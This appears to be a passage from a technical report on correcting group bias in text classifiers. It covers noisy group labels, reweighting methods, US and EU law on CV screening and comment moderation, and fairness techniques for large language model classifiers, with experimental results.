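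Write A for the true group, Ã for the recorded one, and Y for the true class. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the correction cannot widen the gap in either error rate under two conditions. One limits how often the labels are wrong:

P(Ã ≠ A | Y = y, A = 0) + P(Ã ≠ A | Y = y, A = 1) ≤ 1, for each class y

Both probabilities must be below 1. Also, among people of the same group and class, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the classifier's decisions. If either condition fails, the gap can grow.

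The proof rules out harm, but the benefit may be small. Wrong labels mix the groups and make them look more alike than they are, so the method corrects too little. The invented example shows how much this depends on group size. In it, the classifier flags 20% of the 500 harmless comments with an identity term and 5% of the 8,100 without one.

| Errors in the group labels | Measured false positive rate, identity term | Measured false positive rate, no identity term | Measured gap |
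|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.0% | 15.0 points |
| 8% of terms missed, 1% wrongly added | 17.8% | 5.1% | 12.7 points |
| 20% wrong in both groups | 8.0% | 5.2% | 2.7 points |

In the last row, the two error probabilities add up to 0.4, well below the limit of 1. Yet 1,620 comments without an identity term are labelled as having one, about four times as many as the 400 correctly labelled as having one. A developer who relied on these labels would see almost no bias to correct.

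The condition that the errors be unrelated is harder to meet with text. Awasthi and colleagues give the example of inferring race from a surname while predicting creditworthiness from income, where the two sets of errors are plausibly almost unrelated. But a program that infers dialect from a tweet reads the same words as the toxicity classifier. It may recognize only tweets written heavily in the dialect, and those may also be the ones the classifier scores too high. For CVs, a developer can come closer to meeting the condition by inferring the group from the name and removing the name before the classifier reads the rest.

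In an experiment on records of 1,885 people, Awasthi and colleagues predicted drug use and inferred gender from two personality scores. The inferred gender was wrong 40% of the time, but the correction still narrowed the two gaps for amphetamines, from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points and from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, one of the gaps grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points, but it also grew with the true labels, probably because the samples were small. On census records, however, when the researchers put wrong group labels only on people whom the classifier had misjudged, the bias rose steeply even at moderate error rates.

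### Using names only during training

Romanov and colleagues propose a way to use names without turning them into group labels. They represent each name as a word embedding, a list of numbers that a program has learned from how the word occurs in a large collection of text. People with similar backgrounds tend to have names with similar embeddings, so the numbers carry information about race, gender, age and nationality all at once. The method adds a penalty to the loss when these numbers are related to how well the classifier recognizes a person's occupation:

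penalty = average over occupations of ‖ mean of (p − p̄)(n − n̄) ‖

Here p is the probability that the classifier assigns to a person's actual occupation, n is the embedding of the name, and p̄ and n̄ are their averages within that occupation. The expression inside the bars is a covariance, which is zero if p does not rise or fall with any of the numbers in n. A second version sorts the names into clusters and penalizes differences in the average p between clusters.

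The finished classifier doesn't need a person's name, which also helps people whose names suggest the wrong group. A woman called Alex benefits from what the classifier has learned about women's biographies, while a method that guessed her gender from her name at decision time might treat her as a man.

On real biographies the gains were small. With clusters, the gap between women and men fell from 17.3 to 16.5 points and the gap between white and non-white people from 5.1 to 4.7, while the average true positive rate fell from 78.8% to 78.1%. On a version of the biographies without first names and pronouns, doubling the strength of the penalty widened the gender gap from 10.7 to 11.2 points. Romanov and colleagues suspect that the penalty worked mostly for people in the training data, because the gap there was only 5 points. The result for race is also not fully independent, because they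 inferred the race labels from the same names.

The covariance penalty did much better on census records, where it cut the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points. But those records contain no names, so the researchers assigned them from lists matched to each person's recorded race and gender. This made the names more reliable clues to race and gender than real names are.

### Giving more weight to mistakes that form a pattern

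Some methods use no group information. They assume that a badly served group can be identified from the model's errors. An earlier approach concentrated training on the examples with the largest losses, but some of those are outliers or mislabeled. Lahoti and colleagues' adversarially reweighted learning instead looks for regions of the data where errors cluster.

It trains two models in turn. A second model, the adversary, receives each example's features x and label y and produces a number a(x, y) between 0 and 1. The program turns these numbers into weights for all n examples:

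weight(x, y) = 1 + n · a(x, y) / Σ a

If the adversary outputs 0.1 for three examples and 0.9 for a fourth, the first three each get a weight of 1.33 and the fourth gets a weight of 4. The adversary adjusts its outputs to maximize the weighted loss, then the main model adjusts to reduce it. Because the adversary is simple (a linear model worked best), it has to raise the weight of whole regions of examples rather than single out individual ones.

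The method therefore assumes that the features and labels together reveal the group. Lahoti and colleagues checked this on three tables of personal data by predicting race from everything else in the table. A linear model was right 90% of the time on census records and 94% on law school records, but only 61% on records of criminal defendants. If most people in a table belong to one group, a model can reach high accuracy just by always guessing that group. Still, the method helped the worst-served group only on the two tables where the model predicted race accurately. That group's AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on the census records and from 0.790 to 0.798 on the law school records, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on the defendant records.

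Lahoti and colleagues did not test the method on text. Like worst-group training, it may also leave a gap between groups.

### Giving less weight to easy examples

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, start from the opposite end. They suspect that a classifier often relies on group clues when a text is easy for it, because such clues are simple shortcuts. Their method trains a second model, the success detector, to predict from the representation alone whether the classifier will get a text right. The detector never sees the label. If it can still predict the outcome, the classifier has probably used something superficial, and the text counts for less:

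weight = (1 − q)^γ

Here q is the probability the detector gave to the actual outcome, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, a text with q = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with q = 0.6 has a weight of 0.16.

Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on Bias in Bios and on 100,000 tweets, using dialect as the group for the tweets. In the table, "Just Train Twice" trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. The group detector works like BLIND but predicts the group instead of the main model's success. The gaps are root mean squares over the classes, in percentage points.

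| Method | Group information used | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Bios, accuracy | Bios, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 77.9% | 26.7 | 86.4% | 13.6 |
| BLIND | None | 76.1% | 24.0 | 82.6% | 13.7 |
| Just Train Twice | Labels for choosing settings | 76.7% | 19.4 | 84.6% | 13.6 |
| Nullspace projection | Labels in training | 75.6% | 19.6 | 85.3% | 13.1 |
| Group detector | Labels in training | 76.2% | 12.4 | 83.4% | 12.2 |
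| Names and gendered words removed | Word list | – | – | 86.3% | 12.3 |

On the tweets, BLIND closed about a tenth of the gap, while the group detector closed more than half at the same accuracy. On the biographies, BLIND lowered accuracy by nearly four points without narrowing the gap, although the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Deleting names, pronouns and titles narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

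Even the improvement on tweets may not come entirely from the detector. With DeBERTa, a newer language model, the gap fell from 27.0 to 24.3 points, but it also fell to 25.3 in a control whose detector learned from random labels. Orgad and Belinkov found no significant difference between that control and ordinary training.

BLIND's weakness is that it assumes an example is biased if it is easy to classify. A biography that mentions operating on patients is easy to classify as "surgeon" for a legitimate reason, yet the method gives it less weight. The detector also identified the classifier's successes far better than its failures. On the tweets, the method reduced the weight of 94% of the correctly classified examples but only 22% of the misclassified ones, so biased mistakes mostly kept their influence.

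El Kacemi and colleagues tested a penalty that needs no group labels because it targets warmth and competence, two dimensions of stereotypes that supposedly apply to every group. The penalty pushes apart the representations of words that are opposites on these dimensions. Over five runs with LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, the average gap in predicted violations rose from 14.9 to 15.6 points for gender and fell from 11.9 to 11.7 for ethnicity. Pairing the same words at random changed the gaps just as little.

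### When a hard example is only mislabelled

All methods that use the model's errors depend on correct class labels. If an annotator marked a harmless comment as toxic and the model classifies it as harmless, the model's correct answer counts as a mistake. Just Train Twice and adversarial reweighting may then give the comment more weight. BLIND has a similar effect, although it doesn't raise weights. Its detector predicts that the model will succeed on an easy harmless comment. If the model's answer counts as a failure because the label is wrong, the comment keeps most of its weight, while similar comments with correct labels lose theirs.

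Lahoti and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping labels at random in the census records. Both their method and the earlier one, which focuses on the largest losses, did worse as the share of wrong labels grew. They had set the earlier method to protect any group making up at least 20% of the data, and it got much worse once more than 20% of the labels were wrong. Their own method held up better because random errors don't cluster in a region that a simple adversary can find.

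Errors in toxicity labels are often systematic. For example, annotators were more likely to call a tweet offensive when it was in African American English. An adversary can find a cluster of mislabeled tweets like these and could then raise their weight, which would teach the model to flag the dialect more often. Nobody has shown how large this effect would be on text, but a developer who suspects biased annotation should correct the labels before using any of these methods.

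### Measuring bias still takes labels

A developer can train with these methods without ever learning whether they reduced bias. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. Romanov and colleagues could evaluate theirs only for race and gender, although it might also have affected bias by age or nationality. Orgad and Belinkov warn that correcting a model without group labels can create false confidence, because any remaining bias is harder to discover. They recommend collecting a small validation set with group labels.

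How small the sample can be depends on the group. To measure a false positive rate of 20% to within about 5 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 250 harmless comments from that group. In the invented example, harmless comments with an identity term make up 5% of the total, so a random sample would need about 5,000 comments. Searching for identity terms first would reduce this to about 500, but the sample would miss comments that refer to the group in other words.

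The developer can ask a sample of authors to state their group voluntarily, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Inferred labels cost less, but errors in them that are unrelated to the classifier's output make the gap between groups look smaller than it is, so a small measured gap is weak evidence of fairness.

The same sample can also be used to help correct bias, because MinDiff and the learned correction of Ţifrea and colleagues need group labels for only some texts. The developer should keep part of the sample out of training to measure the result.

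### American law on screening CVs

US law restricts how employers who use a classifier to sort CVs may use group labels in their decisions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A provision that Congress added in 1991, *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores for" them or alter their results on any of these grounds. The provision contains no exception for reducing bias.

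If a CV classifier counts as such a test, the provision rules out separate thresholds for women and men. It also appears to rule out group-dependent score transformations and the randomized decisions of Hardt and colleagues. These methods did best in Cruz and Hardt's experiments on tabular data.

Whether group labels may be used in training is less certain. After reweighting or adversarial training, the model scores every applicant by the same rule, without using that person's group label, and the employer applies one cut-off. Romanov and colleagues argue that using names only in training avoids concerns about treating individuals differently. But Title VII also prohibits employment practices for which race or sex was "a motivating factor", and an opponent could argue that race was a motivating factor if the developer used it to choose the training weights. That provision does not mention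 training data, so its wording alone does not settle the question. Inferring an applicant's gender from the CV and changing the score accordingly would be harder to defend than changing only the training weights.

The law also gives employers a reason to measure differences between groups. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group, even without intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but may still lose if it refused a suitable alternative with less impact.

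Federal agencies have changed their position on this doctrine. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, explained in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how the doctrine may apply to selection tools that use AI. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. According to the opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose.

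The opinion does not change Title VII or end private lawsuits and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the opinion does not bind the courts either, and advises employers to review policies that use race or sex in employment decisions. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the department's reasoning and argues that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects workers of every group equally.

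Even on the Justice Department's reading, a plaintiff can win by showing that the practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and that an equally effective alternative would reduce them. A corrected classifier that identifies suitable candidates equally well could be such an alternative. An employer therefore has a reason to compare corrected and uncorrected versions, but cannot safely use different thresholds for different groups to close any remaining gap.

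### European law on collecting the labels

Group labels can be difficult to obtain in the European Union because the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. Inferring ethnicity from names probably does not avoid the rule, because the result is still a record of someone's supposed ethnic origin.

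The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. At first it covered only providers of high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments of July 8, added Article 4a, which extends the exception to companies that deploy AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

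The exception applies only when using the data is strictly necessary. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators in January to keep this condition. A company must first establish that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The company must also secure the data, limit its re-use, and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

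A developer of CV-screening software could therefore collect applicants' ethnic origin for a validation set, or to reweight the training data, if nothing less sensitive would work. Once the labels are deleted, a later audit may need new ones. Group thresholds fit the exception poorly because they require every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. The exception covers only data protection, so equality law still determines whether an employer may apply different thresholds.

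The existing rules for high-risk systems require providers to examine their data for possible bias. The amendments do not themselves oblige anyone to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. For CV screening, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if they are later substantially modified, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

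### Why comment moderation is different

Title VII covers employment, so its ban on different cut-off scores does not apply to a website that decides which comments to publish. The website's labels also often describe the text, such as whether a comment mentions Muslims, rather than the writer's religion, which is sensitive personal data. A comment can still reveal its writer's religion, because people also write about their own, but a website can usually set thresholds by identity term without asking who its users are. Thresholds by dialect come closer to classifying writers by race.

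The EU's AI Act does not list comment moderation as a high-risk use, so before the 2026 amendments a website could not rely on the Act's exception to collect its users' ethnic origin for a bias audit. It now can, under the same strict conditions, because the exception also covers systems that are not high-risk (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU's AI Office has also replaced national authorities as the supervisor, under the Act, of AI built into the largest online platforms.

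## What changes when the classifier is a large language model?

Researchers trained most of the classifiers discussed so far for a single task. A large language model can sort comments without such training because it already follows written instructions. Unless developers fine-tune the model, they have no training examples to balance and no loss to add a penalty to. Their remaining options depend on how much of the model's output and internals they can see.

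### Three ways to classify with a language model

The simplest way is to ask. The developer puts the comment into a prompt with a question such as whether it is toxic, and the model answers yes or no. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, so the developer can also compute a score if the provider reveals these probabilities:

f(x) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.5, the score is 0.375.

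A developer can also train a small classifier on the representations from the model's last layer, leaving the language model unchanged. The third way is to fine-tune the language model itself.

Prompting a large language model requires no labelled comments, but its answers may be less accurate. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues on Civil Comments, Qwen3-4B classified 69.6% of the comments about race correctly when prompted, while BERT, a much smaller model, reached 78.4% after fine-tuning. A prompted model may also apply a different standard from the human raters. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million Civil Comments and flagged 22.3% of them. Measured against the raters' labels, its true positive rate was 65.1% and its false positive rate was 18.8%. These figures imply that the raters considered only about 8% of all the comments toxic, and nearly four in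 five of the flagged comments non-toxic.

### Corrections at each level of access

| What the developer can use | Corrections this adds |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Fairness prompts, selected examples, votes over several answers, randomized decisions |
| Fine-tuning as a service | Balancing, swapping or relabelling the training examples |
| Probabilities of the answers | Group thresholds, score transformations, learned corrections |
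| Representations | A small classifier trained with MinDiff or an adversary, nullspace projection |
| Weights and training code | In-processing applied to the whole model |

Many developers work near the top of this table. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 as a hate speech detector using only its class labels. Without continuous scores, developers cannot adjust the decision threshold.

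The developer can get around this by asking the same question several times and using the share of "yes" answers as a score, or by asking the model to rate its confidence. The quality of these ratings varies between models. Wang and Song (2026) collected them from four models released by Chinese companies in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of the cases it got wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUC of 0.925 compared with 0.778 for MiniMax.

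Taking a majority vote over several answers does not necessarily reduce bias. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B reason about each case 32 times. On Civil Comments, the majority vote violated equalized odds between religions more than a single answer did. The paper then used a second model to score how fair each chain of reasoning was, and gave fairer chains more weight in the vote. This reduced the disparities without lowering accuracy overall, but it requires 32 answers per comment.

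Some providers fine-tune a closed model on a customer's own examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini this way in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. The customer can balance or edit the examples beforehand but normally cannot change the loss, so they can use pre-processing but not in-processing.

### The Google DeepMind study of PaLM 2

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, a 2024 Google DeepMind study, compared corrections at several of these levels. The researchers built two classifiers from the smaller version of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model. One used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", and the other was a logistic regression trained on the model's last-layer representations. The study used 405,130 comments from Civil Comments for training, 21,293 for choosing thresholds and 21,577 for testing. A comment counted as toxic if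 at least one rater had marked it toxic, so every false positive was a comment that no rater had marked toxic.

They measured bias by dividing a group's false positive rate by that of the corresponding majority group (Christians, in the case of religions). A ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

| Comments about | Prompted model | Classifier on representations |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
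| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Hindus | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Transgender people | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Women | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Black people | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Latinos | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Asians | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The ratios alone don't show how large the problem is, because 1.89 could mean 19% against 10% or 1.9% against 1%. The trained classifier was more accurate overall but had higher ratios for most of the worst-affected groups. It probably learned from the training comments which groups often appear in toxic ones, as older classifiers did.

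The researchers then added one of three sentences to the prompt. The first was "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision". The other two made the same request, one specifying comments about religion in general and the other specifying comments about the particular group, such as Jewish people.

On the prompted model, each sentence either improved the AUC but left the ratio high, or lowered both. The model still wrongly flagged comments about Muslims and Jews roughly 40% more often than those about Christians. According to the study, unequal error rates show up only across many comments, while the model processes one at a time. A prompt also has no setting like λ that a developer could adjust to make the model slightly fairer.

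The learned correction of Ţifrea and colleagues, which adds a term to the finished model's output, does have such a setting. It narrowed the gaps of the prompted model without a severe loss in AUC. MinDiff could not be used on that model, because its penalty applies during training and prompting involves no training. Both methods could be used on the representations, and there MinDiff generally gave the better trade-off. This is compatible with the success of group thresholds in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, because those thresholds used each person's group label, which was not available to the learned correction.

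In a last experiment, the correction took its input from a small public model that turns a comment into 128 numbers, instead of from PaLM 2's own representations. It needed only the "yes" and "no" scores from PaLM 2, and the results were only slightly worse. The researchers also applied this correction, fitted to the smaller PaLM 2, to the larger version without refitting it. The gaps narrowed there too, but performance fell more. A developer whose provider replaces the model could therefore keep an old correction for a while, but would probably gain from fitting a new one.

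The study tested only a few handwritten prompts on one family of models and one dataset. Neither classifier did as well as the much cheaper models published with Civil Comments, so at the time there was little reason to use PaLM 2 for this task.

### Fairness prompts on other models

Wang and colleagues had better results with prompts on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. They compared a plain question with three alternatives: adding labelled examples, asking the model to imagine a world without bias, and instructing it to be fair. Each gap below is the sum of every group's distance from the average of the groups, in percentage points.

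| Prompt | Accuracy, race | Accuracy, religion | False positive gap, race | False positive gap, religion | Missed toxic comments gap, race | Missed toxic comments gap, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 69.6% | 77.5% | 7.1 | 21.1 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| With examples | 70.2% | 79.5% | 10.0 | 19.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Imagined world | 71.2% | 80.8% | 4.0 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Fairness instruction | 70.4% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 5.1 |

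The fairness instruction removed more than three quarters of the false positive gap between religions, and accuracy rose slightly. But it widened the gender gap in missed toxic comments from 3.7 to 5.2 points, and the imagined world widened it to 9.2.

Fairness prompts have different effects on other models. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* found that they sometimes helped with Llama 3.2 3B but greatly reduced its accuracy. In *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested salary estimates for Indian workers, a fairness instruction reduced bias in most models but increased it in GLM 5.1. A fairness prompt is easy to try, but it needs to be tested on each model.

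### Usable features from a closed model

Another way to work with a closed model is to ask it additional questions. For Civil Comments, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* asks the model whether a comment is toxic and then, in five separate prompts, whether it mentions Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism. All the questions are multiple choice, and a program records the probability of each answer letter. OpenAI's interface showed only the 20 most likely continuations, so the program gave any missing option a very low value.

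The questions are based on a mathematical result. Under the common group measures, the best fair classifier needs only the probability of each label and the probability of each combination of group and label, given the text. If a language model estimates these probabilities well, the classifier needs no other information from the text.

Suppose that a model considers a comment 60% likely to be toxic and 90% likely to contain an identity term. Treating the two as independent, the program multiplies them:

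| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Identity term | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| No identity term | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A simple fair classifier could add the two toxic numbers, subtract the harmless ones, with "harmless with an identity term" subtracted twice, and flag the comment if the result is positive. Here the result is 0.60 − 0.04 − 0.72 = −0.16, so the comment stays up. If the comment were only 10% likely to contain a term, the result would be 0.60 − 0.36 − 0.08 = 0.16, and the classifier would flag it. The effect resembles a higher threshold for comments with identity terms, except that the classifier uses the model's guess instead of a group label. If a comment may mention any combination of five religions, there are 2⁵ × 2 = 64 numbers instead of four.

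The raw probabilities depend on the wording of the prompt, so the program first adjusts them using a logistic regression fitted to labelled examples. It then applies one of three algorithms. LinearPost calculates a weighted sum like the one above. MinDiff trains a small network with its usual penalty. Reductions retrains a simple classifier many times, changing how heavily errors count for different groups, and picks among the results at random. MinDiff and Reductions are in-processing methods, but the paper calls the whole procedure post-processing because the language model never changes.

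The researchers tested GPT-4o and three open models on Civil Comments, Bias in Bios and three tables of personal data. The algorithms generally improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness compared with the uncorrected predictions. With the open models, the algorithms also worked better on the answer probabilities than on the representations.

This advantage depends on how much labelled data there is. For census records, the method produces four numbers per person, while a representation from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, which makes overfitting more likely when there are only 2,000 training examples. With fewer than 1,000 examples, training on the four numbers gave the best results. But those results soon stopped improving as examples were added, and with many more examples, training on the representations worked better. A developer with an open model and plenty of labelled comments should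 therefore train on the representations.

Leaving out the questions about the group usually made the trade-off worse, but not on Civil Comments or Bias in Bios. In Bias in Bios, the probabilities of the 28 occupations were already enough to predict a person's gender with a balanced accuracy of 88%. The researchers did not compare their method with fairness prompts or with fine-tuning the whole model, so its advantage over either is unproven.

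### Asking again when the answers differ

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a method called FairToT that prompts a model a second time only when its first answers look biased. It replaces the group in a sentence with a placeholder, inserts K different groups in turn, and asks for the probability that each version is hateful. It then calculates how much these probabilities vary:

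θ_S = variance of p₁, …, p_K

A second number, θ_E, measures how much the model's reaction to each group varies from sentence to sentence, averaged over all groups. The method asks again if the combined risk is high enough:

R = 0.5 × θ_S/0.25 + 0.5 × θ_E ≥ 0.35

The new prompt instructs the model to judge the sentence regardless of the group and to give all versions probabilities within 0.02 of each other.

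In tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B on three collections of hateful or offensive texts, the variance fell to almost zero. With GPT-3.5 on one collection, it fell from between 0.11 and 0.12 to about 0.0001 or less. But the prompt also includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the probabilities in a repeating pattern, and the variance of these three numbers is 0.000067. Most of the reported results are very close to that figure, so they mainly show that the models followed the instruction.

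The experiments also provide little evidence that the rule for asking again selects the right cases. Ren and colleagues illustrate bias with a sentence that scores 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants, which gives a θ_S of 0.0063. Even with a θ_E of 0.24, about the highest average they report, R would be only 0.13, and the method would leave the scores unchanged. Yet the average variance after correction is so small that nearly every sentence in the results must have gone through the second prompt. The average variance also stayed at 0.000069 for every threshold they tried between 0.25 and 0.45.

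Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so a model that gave every sentence the same score would do perfectly in their tests. The method also needs at least K + 1 answers for each sentence. Like all swapping, it fails when the bias concerns dialect.

### Tests on models of 2026

Wang and Song tested their four models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences written for hate speech detectors. They used 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, each worded the same way for all seven groups. All four models had balanced accuracy above 95%.

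Two of the models still missed hatred of women more often than hatred of other groups in otherwise identical sentences. The difference was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates when they were about women, or 9%, compared with about 1% on average for the other groups. It classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but called the same sentence about women a personal dislike of one individual. Its explanations differed in this way in 22 of the 30 cases. They match the pattern of errors, though a model's explanation may not reveal how it reached a decision.

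Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The difference for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A developer who puts a definition in a prompt should check which groups it omits.

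False positives looked different, with GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagging 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this came from sentences in which speakers use a slur for their own group, which the test set contains for only some groups. When the wording was identical across groups, the false positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 points above that for other groups. However, HateCheck's sentences are simpler than real comments, so false positives could be worse on real comments.

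*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined two kinds of models built specifically for filtering: guardrails, which check what goes into or comes out of a language model, and filters for training data. Both flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. Human judges would have kept 91.3% of the content that one guardrail flagged. Some systems flag harmless mentions of women, while others miss attacks on them.

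A longer prompt can spell out more borderline cases. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) adds a learned playbook of decision rules, such as one for posts that name a group without disparaging it, to a fixed moderation policy. On HateXplain, a playbook optimized with Gemini 4 Argon led to a macro-F1 score (the average F1 over the three categories) of 68.4%, but the false positive rate for hate speech in the subgroups was still 16.8%.

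### Is prompting a fourth approach?

Choosing examples for a prompt resembles pre-processing. The developer can balance groups and labels among the examples or flip labels, much as Kamiran and Calders did with training data. But the model's weights stay the same, so its decisions still depend on everything it learned in training as well as on the few examples in the prompt. An instruction to be fair is less like any of the three approaches. It changes neither the training examples nor the training procedure, and the model makes a new judgment, whereas in post-processing a program adjusts an existing score. Li and colleagues treat both kinds of prompting as separate from the three approaches, which is clearer because a prompt can be combined with any of them.

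They also compared prompting with the older methods, though only on tables of personal data, which they converted into text. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples. On average, the older methods produced gaps between groups that were 48% to 60% smaller than those from prompting GPT-4o-mini, and their accuracy was 11% higher. Newer models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result.

The right examples could still help individual models greatly. On census records, a genetic search for examples reduced GPT-5's gap in true positive rates between men and women from 31.6 to 7.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 82.7%. But the same kind of search widened Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap from 14.2 to 16.7 points. Flipping the labels of some examples reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 83.4% to 53.6% when the groups were defined by race.

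Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers of each group and label. When Li and colleagues switched from such a test set to one with realistic proportions, the average violation of demographic parity more than doubled.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on all the training data, pre-processed to reduce bias. This made the gaps 42% to 54% smaller than putting examples in a prompt did, and most of the improvement came from the pre-processing. With GPT-4o-mini, the gaps were about 40% smaller than after fine-tuning on the original data, and accuracy was 2% lower. Older methods may have less of an advantage on text, where a language model's knowledge of language matters more, but the experiment shows that pre-processing can work on a model whose weights the developer never sees.
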